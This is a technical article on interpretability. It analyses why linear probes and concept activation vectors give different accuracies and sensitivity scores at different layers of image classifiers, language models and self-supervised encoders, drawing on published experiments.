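Researchers usually fit CAVs on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, so balanced accuracy is often the better comparison. In the example, 36 of every 100 images are striped, and the rule identifies only the 20 that belong to the two striped classes. It classifies all 64 images without stripes correctly. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (20/36 + 1)/2 ≈ 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

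The ceiling applies only at the collapsed layer, so collapse can raise or lower a probe's accuracy. If a probe for stripes is 95% accurate in the middle of the network, accuracy must fall to 84% by the collapsed layer. If it is 70% accurate there, accuracy can rise to 84%, even though the network has discarded every difference between striped and plain images of the same class.

The argument also depends on the collapse being exact. If the striped images of each class sit a tiny distance from the plain ones, in a direction perpendicular to all the class means, then a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction separates the two groups perfectly, however small the distance. The accuracy of an ideal linear classifier drops from 100% to 84% only when the distance reaches zero. A real probe will fail sooner because of its penalty on large weights, the limited number of examples, and other variation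 within the classes, but a class can still look very compact and keep a good deal of detail that a probe can read.

### What survives in real networks

Hermann and Lampinen tested what happens to features that a task doesn't need. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and drew training sets in which the three features were uncorrelated. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the features, with seven possible answers, and fitted linear classifiers for all three. If the representations had collapsed completely, a linear classifier for either of the other two would be right one time in seven, or 14.3%.

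In both architectures, linear classifiers decoded the trained feature more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one, unless accuracy was already at its maximum. They decoded the two irrelevant features less accurately after training, but still better than chance. Training therefore removed some of the irrelevant information, or at least made it harder to decode.

In AlexNet, accuracy for the irrelevant features was highest at the last convolutional layer and then fell through the fully connected layers. Training can't be the only cause, because accuracy also fell through the same layers of the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen had also narrowed those layers to 29 units each, which limits how much extra information they can carry, and they describe the effect of width as an open question. Comparing trained and untrained networks at the same layer avoids both problems.

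In another of their experiments, simple features survived more easily than complex ones. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits encoded a feature that a linear classifier could read from the input, and the other half encoded one that required an XOR computation. The XOR feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the simple feature agreed with it. At the last hidden layer, a linear classifier could read the simple feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label. It could read the XOR feature reliably only when the network relied on that feature, and nonlinear classifiers hardly did better. Single digits remained readable with about 80% accuracy even when their half of the input was useless. An irrelevant feature may thus persist if it is easy to read from the input, but a feature that takes several steps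 to compute is unlikely to appear unless the task requires it.

Replacing the readout gives further evidence that penultimate activations contain more than the class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to tell waterbirds from landbirds on the Waterbirds dataset, where 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. The network classified 98.1% of images correctly on average, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then froze all the other layers and trained a new readout on a small set in which the four combinations were equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell to 94.2%.

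Complete collapse would have made this improvement impossible. If every test image's activations were at one of two points, about a quarter of the worst group would be at the wrong one. A new readout could keep the two answers, swap them or give the same answer for both points, and none of these would raise the lowest accuracy of any group above 74.9%. The activations must therefore have separated the birds better than the original readout did.

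The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without pretraining, on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The harder picture always matched the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. Even when the digit always matched, the new classifier did well if the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much worse at telling cars from trucks.

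The feature recovered in these experiments was relevant to the label, so the experiments don't show that every irrelevant detail survives. Late layers also vary in how well they preserve relevant features. On images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its readout on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. The ordinary network's penultimate layer evidently contained more information about shape than the original readout used, but probably less than a network can extract when the task requires it.

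In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse itself by tracking a version of the scatter ratio, which should approach zero if the classes collapse. They used ResNet-50 on two image tasks, including Waterbirds, and BERT on two language tasks. The ratio fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed fairly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. On each task, the ratios for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

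These measurements are weaker evidence about the penultimate layer than they seem. For ResNet-50, Hill and colleagues used the full grid before pooling, which has 100,352 numbers per image. Differences in a bird's position in the image therefore count as spread within a class, although pooling removes most of them before the readout. Three of the four tasks also have only two classes. In those tasks, the scatter ratio excludes any spread perpendicular to the line joining the class means, so even a ratio of zero wouldn't show that other concepts had disappeared.

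The study's main finding is that the retrained readouts did better than the original ones mostly when their training data had a better balance of groups, such as waterbirds on land. This fits the view that the activations already contained the necessary information and the original readout had learned to weight it badly.

### When accuracy rises, stays level or falls

These results suggest that a concept's course depends mainly on how readable it is early on and how it relates to the classes.

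| Readable in early layers? | Relation to the trained classes | Likely course with depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Helps to identify the class, or follows from it | Rises | Objects in a scene classifier |
| Yes | Follows almost entirely from the class | Stays high | A colour that only certain classes have |
| Yes | Varies within classes | Stays level with weak compression, falls with strong compression | Colour in a network trained to name shapes |
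| No | Unrelated to the class | Stays low | An XOR feature that the labels don't depend on |

Many concepts fall between these cases. Wheels help to identify cars, so training may make wheels separable at some layer. Once a layer has separated cars from everything else, later layers no longer need to represent wheels, and the accuracy for wheels may fall toward the ceiling. The number of part detectors in VGG-16 peaked two layers before the last convolutional layer, which is consistent with this rise and fall, although it isn't a measure of separability.

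A concept can be useful for the task without becoming easier to read from the network. When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour equally perfect predictors of the label, a linear classifier could read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet. Shape was much harder to read, and at two of the layers it was harder to read than in an untrained network. Similarly, when shape and texture both predicted the label, texture was harder to read than shape. In each case, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before it, and that feature alone was enough to identify the class.

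The ceiling may also explain why "lined" kept its rank in ResNet-50 while "wave" did not. Lines may be typical of certain ImageNet classes and rare in others, while wavy patterns may be spread more evenly across classes. Checking this would require knowing how often each texture appears in each class. If this explanation is right, the textures whose accuracy falls most in the last stage should be those that are hardest to predict from the class.

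## Language models and models trained without labels

In an image classifier, a concept that follows from the class usually stays readable all the way to the readout. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token of a text. Self-supervised image models take their targets from the images themselves, for example by learning to give two crops of one photograph similar activations. Most concepts people ask about don't follow from these targets, and probes for such concepts often work best in the middle of the network.

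### What next-token prediction requires of the last layer

In ResNet-50, the penultimate activation has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 classes. The activation can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, so it can retain details unrelated to the class without affecting the loss. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the penultimate activation has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. In language models, any change in the penultimate activation normally changes the probability of some token, so a concept can be read from that activation only if it affects the prediction of the next token.

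That trace can be faint. Suppose a probe reads the model's activations at the period after "The city of Paris is in France" or "The city of Paris is in Japan". The next word is likely to be much the same in both cases, even if the model represents the second sentence as false.

Earlier layers also supply information to later positions. In each block, attention at later positions uses the activations that enter the block at the period. The last block's output at the period goes only to the readout for that position. Training can therefore favor keeping a sentence's truth in a middle layer, where later positions can use it, but there is little benefit in carrying it into the final activation.

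*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes the late layers as a gradual readout, because their activations are already close to a linear function of the vocabulary logits. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyzes when a linear probe should succeed on the activations of a model trained to predict tokens. In "traveled to Jordan", other place names could replace "Jordan". If words of one category occur in similar contexts, training places them close together, and the evidence for the category becomes roughly linear in the activation. A concept that determines which words fit should therefore remain readable even in the late layers, near the output.

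### Middle layers and "concept depth"

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer of several models to represent texts in 32 tasks, such as classifying the emotion in a message or judging how similar two sentences are. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in masked words; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

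Only ten of the 32 tasks are classification tasks. Most of the others compare texts by the distance or angle between their activations. An injective affine map can change these distances and angles without affecting linear separability. The results show that middle layers are more useful as general representations, but not that concepts always stop being linearly separable by the last layer.

Jin, Yu and colleagues measured linear readability directly in *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024). They fitted logistic regression probes at each layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. The table gives held-out accuracy for six of the datasets in Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers.

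| What the probe predicts | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | 67% depth | 83% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a city is in the stated country | 59.0% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Whether a film review is positive | 73.0% | 90.0% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Whether a tweet is hateful | 73.7% | 79.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Whether a headline is sarcastic | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
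| The answer to a question that needs several facts | 51.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% | 73.3% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| Whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it | 69.0% | 60.5% | 76.5% | 88.0% | 78.5% | 57.0% |

The answer to the coin question depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is XOR with more inputs. The probe's accuracy falls 31 points between two thirds of the way through the model and the last layer. The dataset has only 500 questions, and with a fifth of them held out, the standard error is up to 5 points, far too small to explain this drop. The probes for hateful tweets and positive reviews are most accurate at the last layer. Jin and colleagues recorded activations inside each block, after the normalization that precedes the feed-forward step, so these "last layer" figures don't quite describe the penultimate activation.

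Jin and colleagues conclude that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers, which they call "concept depth". The argument is partly circular, since they also used the depth at which probes succeed to sort the datasets into easy and complex. Their independent measure of difficulty, the accuracy of three language models that answered the questions directly, doesn't always match that depth. Judging whether statements are common knowledge was the second hardest task for these models, with 65% accuracy, yet probe accuracy on this task leveled off in early layers.

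Even that early plateau in accuracy is misleading. In Gemma-7B's first layer, the probe for common knowledge was 73.7% accurate, but its F1 score was only 0.05, which means it found hardly any of the positive examples. A better measure here is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUC rose from 0.61 in the first layer to 0.75 at half depth, while accuracy increased by just over one percentage point.

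### Truth and harmful intent

The layer at which a probe can tell true statements from false ones depends on how the model must work out the truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activations at the period that ends each statement. For simple facts about cities, the probes were almost perfectly accurate from early or middle layers. They succeeded only at much later layers for arithmetic statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for statements about how many cities in a list of five or six are in a given country. With only two cities in the list, the probes succeeded early, probably because the model can compare two facts without counting.

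In the early layers, a probe could be highly accurate without detecting truth. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe fitted on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near 0 on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning that it almost always ranked false negations above true ones. A direction that encodes whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

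Poulis and colleagues traced the change by measuring a general direction, which predicts truth with the same sign for plain and negated statements, and a sign-flipping direction, which predicts it with opposite signs. At layer 7, the sign-flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, which Poulis and colleagues regard as a transitional stage.

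Many studies from 2026 report a peak before the output for probes that detect hallucinations, meaning false statements a model generates:

- In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the AUC peaks at layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.880. For Qwen2.5-7B it falls slightly, from 0.867 at layer 20 to 0.848 at layer 26.
- In *DRIFT* (2026), the peak is near layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, but near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, whose curve also fluctuates considerably.
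- In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes with a hidden layer peak at blocks 14 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B on three natural-language datasets. On a synthetic dataset the peak is at block 28, but several late blocks reach an AUC of 1.000 there, so the exact position of the peak is arbitrary.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two concepts in Qwen3-1.7B. Whether the model's answer is correct was most readable in the middle of the network. Whether the model refuses to answer, rather than answering wrongly, became steadily more readable with depth and peaked at the deepest block, with a balanced accuracy of 87.4%. A refusal usually begins with different words from an answer, so the last layers have to encode it, while a wrong answer can begin much like a right one. The architecture and training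 are the same for both concepts, so this contrast is good evidence that a concept's relation to the next token affects which layer it is most readable in.

Results for harmful intent are mixed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behavior in fine-tuned models performed best around layers 32 to 48 and slightly worse at the end. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes that separated hazardous cases from benign ones in Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC between 0.954 and 0.982 at all 28 layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the distance that harmful prompts extend along a "harm direction" rose continuously from layer 8 to layer 32. This distance doesn't measure how accurately a probe can identify harmful prompts, and it can grow simply because activations get larger with depth, as they do in OLMo.

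Wording may explain the flat curves, since the words of a prompt can be read from the earliest layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, probes for harmful requests beat a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

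Moving to a later layer can also make a probe's failures more extreme. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, all at layers between 18 and 36 of 80. Ordinary validation had picked layer 4 for one probe, and its AUCs there ranged from 0.47 to 0.65. At layer 22 they ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, so the probe did much better on some tests but ranked examples largely backwards on others.

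### The choice of token position

In a language model, information moves between token positions as depth increases. A probe applied only to the period at the end of a statement may become accurate at layer 12 because the model computes whether the statement is true at that position, or because attention copies the result from the preceding word. Plotting accuracy by layer for a single position can't distinguish these two explanations.

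In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of layer and token position. They had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B navigate a small grid and write out their reasoning before each move. To label a position, they cut the reasoning off there and forced the model to choose a direction. They then used a probe to predict this choice from the activation, where chance accuracy was 25%.

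They used a "Jacobian lens" to find promising positions without labels. It multiplies an activation by the average matrix of derivatives between its layer and the final layer, then applies the model's unembedding. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They defined an activation's "loudness" as the logarithm of the total probability of direction words, such as "left" and "up".

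In GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes at the loudest positions had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% at layer 15 and 81.8% at layer 17, the best layer, and accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. Position mattered more than layer, with accuracy 12 to 16 points higher at the loudest positions than at random ones at every layer. In the Qwen model, the difference reached 25 points. Probing a poorly chosen position could therefore miss a concept at every layer.

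The same experiment shows that a concept can be readable long before it takes the form of an output token. When Dimofte and colleagues took the lens's highest-scoring direction as the prediction, accuracy at layer 15 was 26.6%, barely above chance. The probe reached 80% at the same layer, so the information was already present, but not yet along the directions the lens associates with the four words.

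The token position a probe reads from matters less if attention has already spread the information across positions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for Gemma-3-27B's preferences did almost equally well at three positions between the user's message and the model's reply, while probes on an average over the task's tokens did visibly worse. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found that a sentence's grammatical construction could be read with more than 90% accuracy from layer 2 onward at every token probed, even at determiners such as "the". This is possible because each position in BERT receives information from the whole sentence. In a model that predicts the next token, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so an opening "the" can't encode what follows.

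### Image models that discard their last layers

Researchers who train image models without labels often remove the last layers after training. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colors. The network learns to produce similar outputs for versions of the same photograph and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. During training, the main network, or trunk, has a small network called the projector on top, which users later remove.

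In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with a three-layer projector and fitted linear probes for the ImageNet classes. Across several self-supervised methods, the probe on the trunk was up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than the one on the projector's last layer. With ordinary supervised training, the probe on the projector's last layer was more accurate.

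A mismatch between the training target and the probe's task could explain the difference. SimCLR trains the network to ignore whatever the alterations change, and some of that information may help to identify an object. To test this, Bordes and colleagues kept SimCLR's loss but changed which images counted as a matching pair. When they paired different images of the same class, the projector's last layer became much better than the trunk for ImageNet classes. When they paired each image with its nearest neighbor in another self-supervised model, the trunk's advantage shrank on several tasks. Much of the effect therefore depends on the training target, and adding a projector doesn't inevitably produce it.

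The mismatch can also occur in a network trained with labels. Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict an object's rotation in computer-generated scenes. Rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the lamp's position was easiest to read three to five layers earlier.

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found similar effects in a much larger model, whose 50-layer image encoder learns to match images with their captions. They kept the encoder's weights fixed and tested each layer on tasks that require detailed spatial information. The table compares the encoder with AIMv2-3B, trained on captioning, and DINOv2-g, trained without text. Higher scores are better for tracking and segmentation, but lower is better for depth estimation, where the score is an error.

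| Encoder | Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Tracking objects | 32 of 50 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| Perception Encoder | Segmentation | 44 of 50 | 41.5 | 38.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Depth estimation | 39 of 50 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
| AIMv2-3B | Tracking objects | 13 of 24 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| AIMv2-3B | Segmentation | 20 of 24 | 41.6 | 31.9 |
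| DINOv2-g | Tracking objects | 40 of 40 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| DINOv2-g | Segmentation | 37 of 40 | 48.7 | 48.4 |

Only segmentation, which assigns each part of the image to a category, uses a linear probe here. Tracking compares activations between video frames without fitting a probe, so its larger decline may partly reflect distorted distances rather than lost separability.

Bolya and colleagues found a cause for the decline in tracking. Up to layer 32, attention stays mostly local. At layer 33, several background positions become "global tokens" that every other position attends to, and they gather information about the whole image. This information helps with matching the image to a caption but not with locating an object's edges. The change at layer 33 doesn't explain the other peaks, which come well after it.

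They then removed the last three layers, connected the encoder to a language model, and trained both to answer questions about images and describe them. The last layer of the resulting encoder was the best one in every category of language task, including locating an object from a description, which the new training data did not cover. The information was already in the middle layers, and the new training carried it to the last layer.

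### Is next-token prediction itself the cause?

Skean and colleagues offer another explanation for the peaks in language models. They measured how widely the activations of a text's tokens spread over different directions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the activations, and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, this "prompt entropy" is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

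The entropy is zero when all the activations lie along one line, and it reaches $\log n$ when they spread equally over $n$ perpendicular directions. It dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, which predicts tokens from left to right, but changes much less in BERT. Skean and colleagues suggest that left-to-right prediction makes the middle layers compress the text, which removes noise and leaves better representations.

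Probe accuracy for ImageNet classes rose all the way to the last layer in four image models: ViT, which is trained with labels, and BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which are trained without them. In AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in sequence, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that sequential prediction is the main cause of this peak.

Other evidence suggests that left-to-right prediction can't be the only reason middle layers do better than the last. BERT and the Perception Encoder don't predict from left to right, but BERT's middle layers also did better than its last, and the Perception Encoder's best layer depends on the task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites image models trained to color grayscale pictures, whose middle layers are more effective for classification. DINOv2-g does best at its last layer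 on tracking, but Bolya and colleagues found that its performance on reading text in images peaks in the middle layers and then drops significantly.

A mismatch with the training target explains these cases more easily. It also explains MAE and DINOv2, because both are trained with extra layers that users later discard, so the last remaining layer didn't produce the training output. BEiT is harder to explain, since it predicts hidden patches directly from its last layer. Sequential prediction may still have a separate effect, as the contrast with AIM suggests.

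### What "the layer before the output" means

Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier replaces the unembedding with a readout for the classes, and the loss depends only on the class labels. The loss then affects the last layers as it does in a supervised image classifier, so how readable a concept is near the output should depend on its relation to the classes. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments is one example. The closest controlled evidence comes from images, where using class-based pairs in SimCLR and giving the Perception Encoder new training both moved the best layer to the end.

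The activation that enters the readout differs between these models:

| Model | What the readout scores | Activation that enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Every token in the vocabulary | The vector at one position, after the final normalization |
| BERT or RoBERTa fine-tuned as a classifier | The classes | Usually the first token's vector, after one more small nonlinear layer |
| Encoder trained with captions | A list of candidate captions | The image's output vector, scaled to length one |
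| SimCLR trunk with a new linear classifier | The classes of the new task | The trunk's pooled output |

SimCLR has no fixed readout during training, because its loss compares the projector's outputs for different images. The trunk's output is then several layers from the network's output, but it becomes the penultimate activation when a linear classifier fitted to the trunk replaces the projector. An explanation of this classifier can use that layer and ignore the projector.

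In a language model, the penultimate activation is a reasonable choice for a question about the next token, such as whether the model is about to refuse. It is a poor choice for checking whether the model has represented a concept at all. In Gemma-7B, a probe for the state of a coin is right 88% of the time at two thirds of the depth, but judging by a probe at the last layer, the model can hardly keep track of the coin. The penultimate activation at one position also determines only one token. If the truth of a statement affects an answer several words later, the effect travels through the earlier layers at the statement's position, so an explanation based on the penultimate activation has to use the position where the model produces the answer.

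## Why concept directions and scores differ between layers

A conceptual sensitivity combines the gradient of a logit with a CAV, and both change from layer to layer. The chain rule links the gradients at two layers exactly, but no such rule links the CAVs, because the user fits a separate one at each layer. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on auditing which concepts a network relies on, lists inconsistent scores at adjacent layers among the known instabilities of CAV-based methods.

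### The chain rule between two layers

Let $F$ be the part of the network that turns the activation $a$ of an earlier layer into the activation of a later one. Its Jacobian $J(a)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the later numbers with respect to the earlier ones. A tiny step $\epsilon v$ at the earlier layer moves the later activation by $\epsilon J(a)v$, and the rest of the network receives only the later activation. The logit's derivatives at the two layers therefore satisfy

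$$\nabla h_{\text{early}}(a)\cdot v = \nabla h_{\text{late}}(F(a))\cdot J(a)v$$

The sensitivity along $v$ at the earlier layer equals the derivative along $J(a)v$ at the later one. If the later CAV points along $J(a)v$ for every image of a class, both layers have the same TCAV score. But fitting the later CAV doesn't use $v$ or $J$, so that CAV can point in a different direction.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose $F$ applies a ReLU to each of two numbers, and the readout subtracts the second result from the first to get the class logit. At the earlier layer, two images with the concept have activations (8, 13) and (10, 13), and two images without it have (−6, 1) and (−8, 1). The ReLU leaves the first pair of activations unchanged and maps both activations in the second pair to (0, 1). At both layers, the second number is 13 for images with the concept and 1 for images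 without it, so it separates the groups perfectly. The images of the class being explained have two positive numbers, for example (5, 2) or (6, 3).

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with the concept | (9, 13) | (9, 13) |
| Mean without the concept | (−7, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Difference of means | (16, 12) | (9, 12) |
| CAV | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sensitivity of every class image | 0.2 | −0.2 |
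| TCAV score | 1 | 0 |

Moving (5, 2) one unit along the earlier CAV gives (5.8, 2.6) and raises the logit from 3 to 3.2. Moving the original point one unit along the later CAV gives (5.6, 2.8) and lowers the logit from 3 to 2.8.

The ReLU doesn't change the class images, so $J$ is the identity matrix there and $Jv$ is still (0.8, 0.6). The later CAV differs only because the ReLU moved the images without the concept, which narrowed the gap between the groups in the first number from 16 to 9. Both scores are correct for the steps they measure, and the reversal isn't specific to the difference of means, since a support vector machine (SVM) produces the same two signs.

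### When two directions can match for every input

In real networks, $J$ also varies from input to input. If an image in the example had a negative first number, the ReLU would block that part of the step, $Jv$ would be (0, 0.6), and the sensitivity would be −0.6. No single direction in the later layer can then match $v$ for all images.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, worked out when a match is possible. They call the CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ of two layers consistent if, for every input,

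$$F(a + v_1) = F(a) + v_2$$

They proved that, for a differentiable $F$, two nonzero vectors can satisfy this only if

$$F(a) = g(a) + Ma + b$$

where $M$ is a nonzero matrix, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is periodic with period $v_1$, meaning that $g(a + v_1) = g(a)$.

Their proof differentiates the definition, finds that the derivative of $F$ must repeat with period $v_1$, and integrates. A shorter argument also covers the ReLU, which isn't differentiable at zero. Choose any matrix with $Mv_1 = v_2$ and let $g(a) = F(a) - Ma$. Then

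$$g(a + v_1) = F(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = g(a)$$

so $g$ has period $v_1$. Conversely, a step of $v_1$ shifts any $F$ of this form by exactly $Mv_1$, which must not be zero.

For a linear layer, the only match for $v_1$ is $Mv_1$. For a sigmoid, a smooth function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, $v_1$ never has a match. For a ReLU, a match exists only if every number that $v_1$ changes stays on the same side of zero for all inputs, and at least one stays positive.

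Nicolson and colleagues think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic function whose period is a CAV. The theorem also allows a more ordinary case, though, because any function that is constant along $v_1$ has $v_1$ as a period, however nonlinear it is in other directions. If a block with a shortcut connection computes $a + B(a)$ and $B$ is constant along $v_1$, then $v_1$ passes through the block unchanged. ResNet-50 applies another ReLU after each such addition, which brings back the restriction on signs.

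To find out how close real CAVs come to a match, Nicolson and colleagues measured the consistency error

$$\lVert F(a + v_1) - (F(a) + v_2) \rVert$$

in a pretrained ResNet-50 and in a small convolutional network. They scaled each step to about 1% of the average length of the layer's activations. The ordinary CAV for the same concept had a lower error than a random direction or a CAV fitted to two sets of random images, so CAVs at different layers do have something in common. A vector that they optimized by gradient descent to minimize the error did better still, but its error wasn't zero either.

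These comparisons separate two causes. The error that remains after optimization comes from the nonlinearity, since no choice of $v_2$ removes it. The gap between the optimized vector and the ordinary CAV comes from fitting the two layers separately. Step length matters less. When Nicolson and colleagues varied the later step between zero and twice its standard length, the lowest error was not much smaller.

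### How often the scores disagree

Inconsistent CAVs don't necessarily give different TCAV scores, because the scores depend only on the signs of the directional derivatives. Nicolson and colleagues looked for contradictory scores between layers using Elements, a synthetic dataset they built for such tests. Each image shows four objects that vary in color, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "solid red squares". Classifiers for the shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested. Yet for "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at the fourth convolutional layer and a negative one at the fifth.

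The positive score is probably the misleading one, because the rule used to label the images implies that a concept outside a class's definition should lower the logit or have no significant effect. With natural images, users have no such rule to check scores against.

In the ResNet-50, classifiers for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. At the second-to-last block, stripes appeared to count in favor of both "tiger" and "leopard", while the scores at earlier blocks showed no sensitivity to stripes for either class. Leopards have spots rather than stripes, so the later score isn't clearly better. Nicolson and colleagues also report a melanoma classifier in which the score for the concept "ruler" changed sign between two layers.

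To measure how common such cases are, they computed a consistency score for each pair of a class and a concept. If $p$ is the fraction of layers where the TCAV score exceeds the average score of random CAVs, the consistency score is

$$S = |2p - 1|$$

It is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-50, eight late blocks |
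| Pairs of class and concept | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with a score of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with a score of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that six layers fall on one side and two on the other. If each layer's side were an independent coin toss, the mean score would be 0.27 and about 93% of pairs would score 0.5 or less. So the layers usually agree on the direction of the effect, at least in the late blocks of ResNet-50. The measure ignores the size of the effect, so a TCAV score that rises from 0.55 to 0.95 across layers counts as full agreement if the baseline is 0.5.

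Scores may differ between layers partly because the layers' CAVs represent different versions of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that maximize the dot product between a layer's activation and a CAV. For "car", earlier layers of the ResNet-50 produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognizable sections of cars. If a class logit responds differently to boxes and to cars, the scores for these layers should differ.

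A CAV also captures whatever tends to occur with its concept. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red objects, and "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles". The network probably didn't use color in its decisions, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. If two layers mix the concepts to different degrees, their scores for "red" can differ even if the network's use of color doesn't.

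### SVM normals and differences of means

The fitting method is another source of disagreement. A classifier's weights depend on the noise in the activations as well as on the concept, as *Navigating Neural Space* demonstrates with a two-dimensional example. The concept adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second alone, so its true direction is (1, 0). Both numbers contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a further source of noise with variance 1 moves the activation back and forth along the direction $(\sin\varphi, \cos\varphi)$. Among all weight vectors that respond equally strongly to the concept, the one with the least noise in its output is

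$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\varphi\cos\varphi}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\varphi}\right)$$

For $\varphi = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, this is (1, −0.5), 27 degrees away from the concept's direction. The second number contains no information about the concept, but it shares some noise with the first, so subtracting half of it cancels part of that noise. The paper proves that logistic regression favors this vector over the true direction on average, and that an SVM does too when there are enough examples and the groups are separable. The difference of means approaches (1, 0) as the number of examples grows, because the noise averages out.

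The deviation can make a model appear sensitive to a concept when it isn't. In the paper's next example, a linear model has the weights (1, −1) and the concept's direction is (1, 1), so the true sensitivity is zero. The difference of means gives zero for every direction of the noise, but the sensitivity computed from the SVM normal changes as the noise rotates, even though the model and the concept stay the same. Two layers of a network generally have different noise, so their SVM normals can disagree for this reason alone.

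Even a linear layer can reverse the sign of an SVM-based score, because the normal of the SVM's hyperplane doesn't generally transform the way activations do. If the layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$, it also multiplies their means by $W$, so the difference of means changes from $v$ to $Wv$. By the chain rule, a score based on the difference of means is therefore the same before and after the layer.

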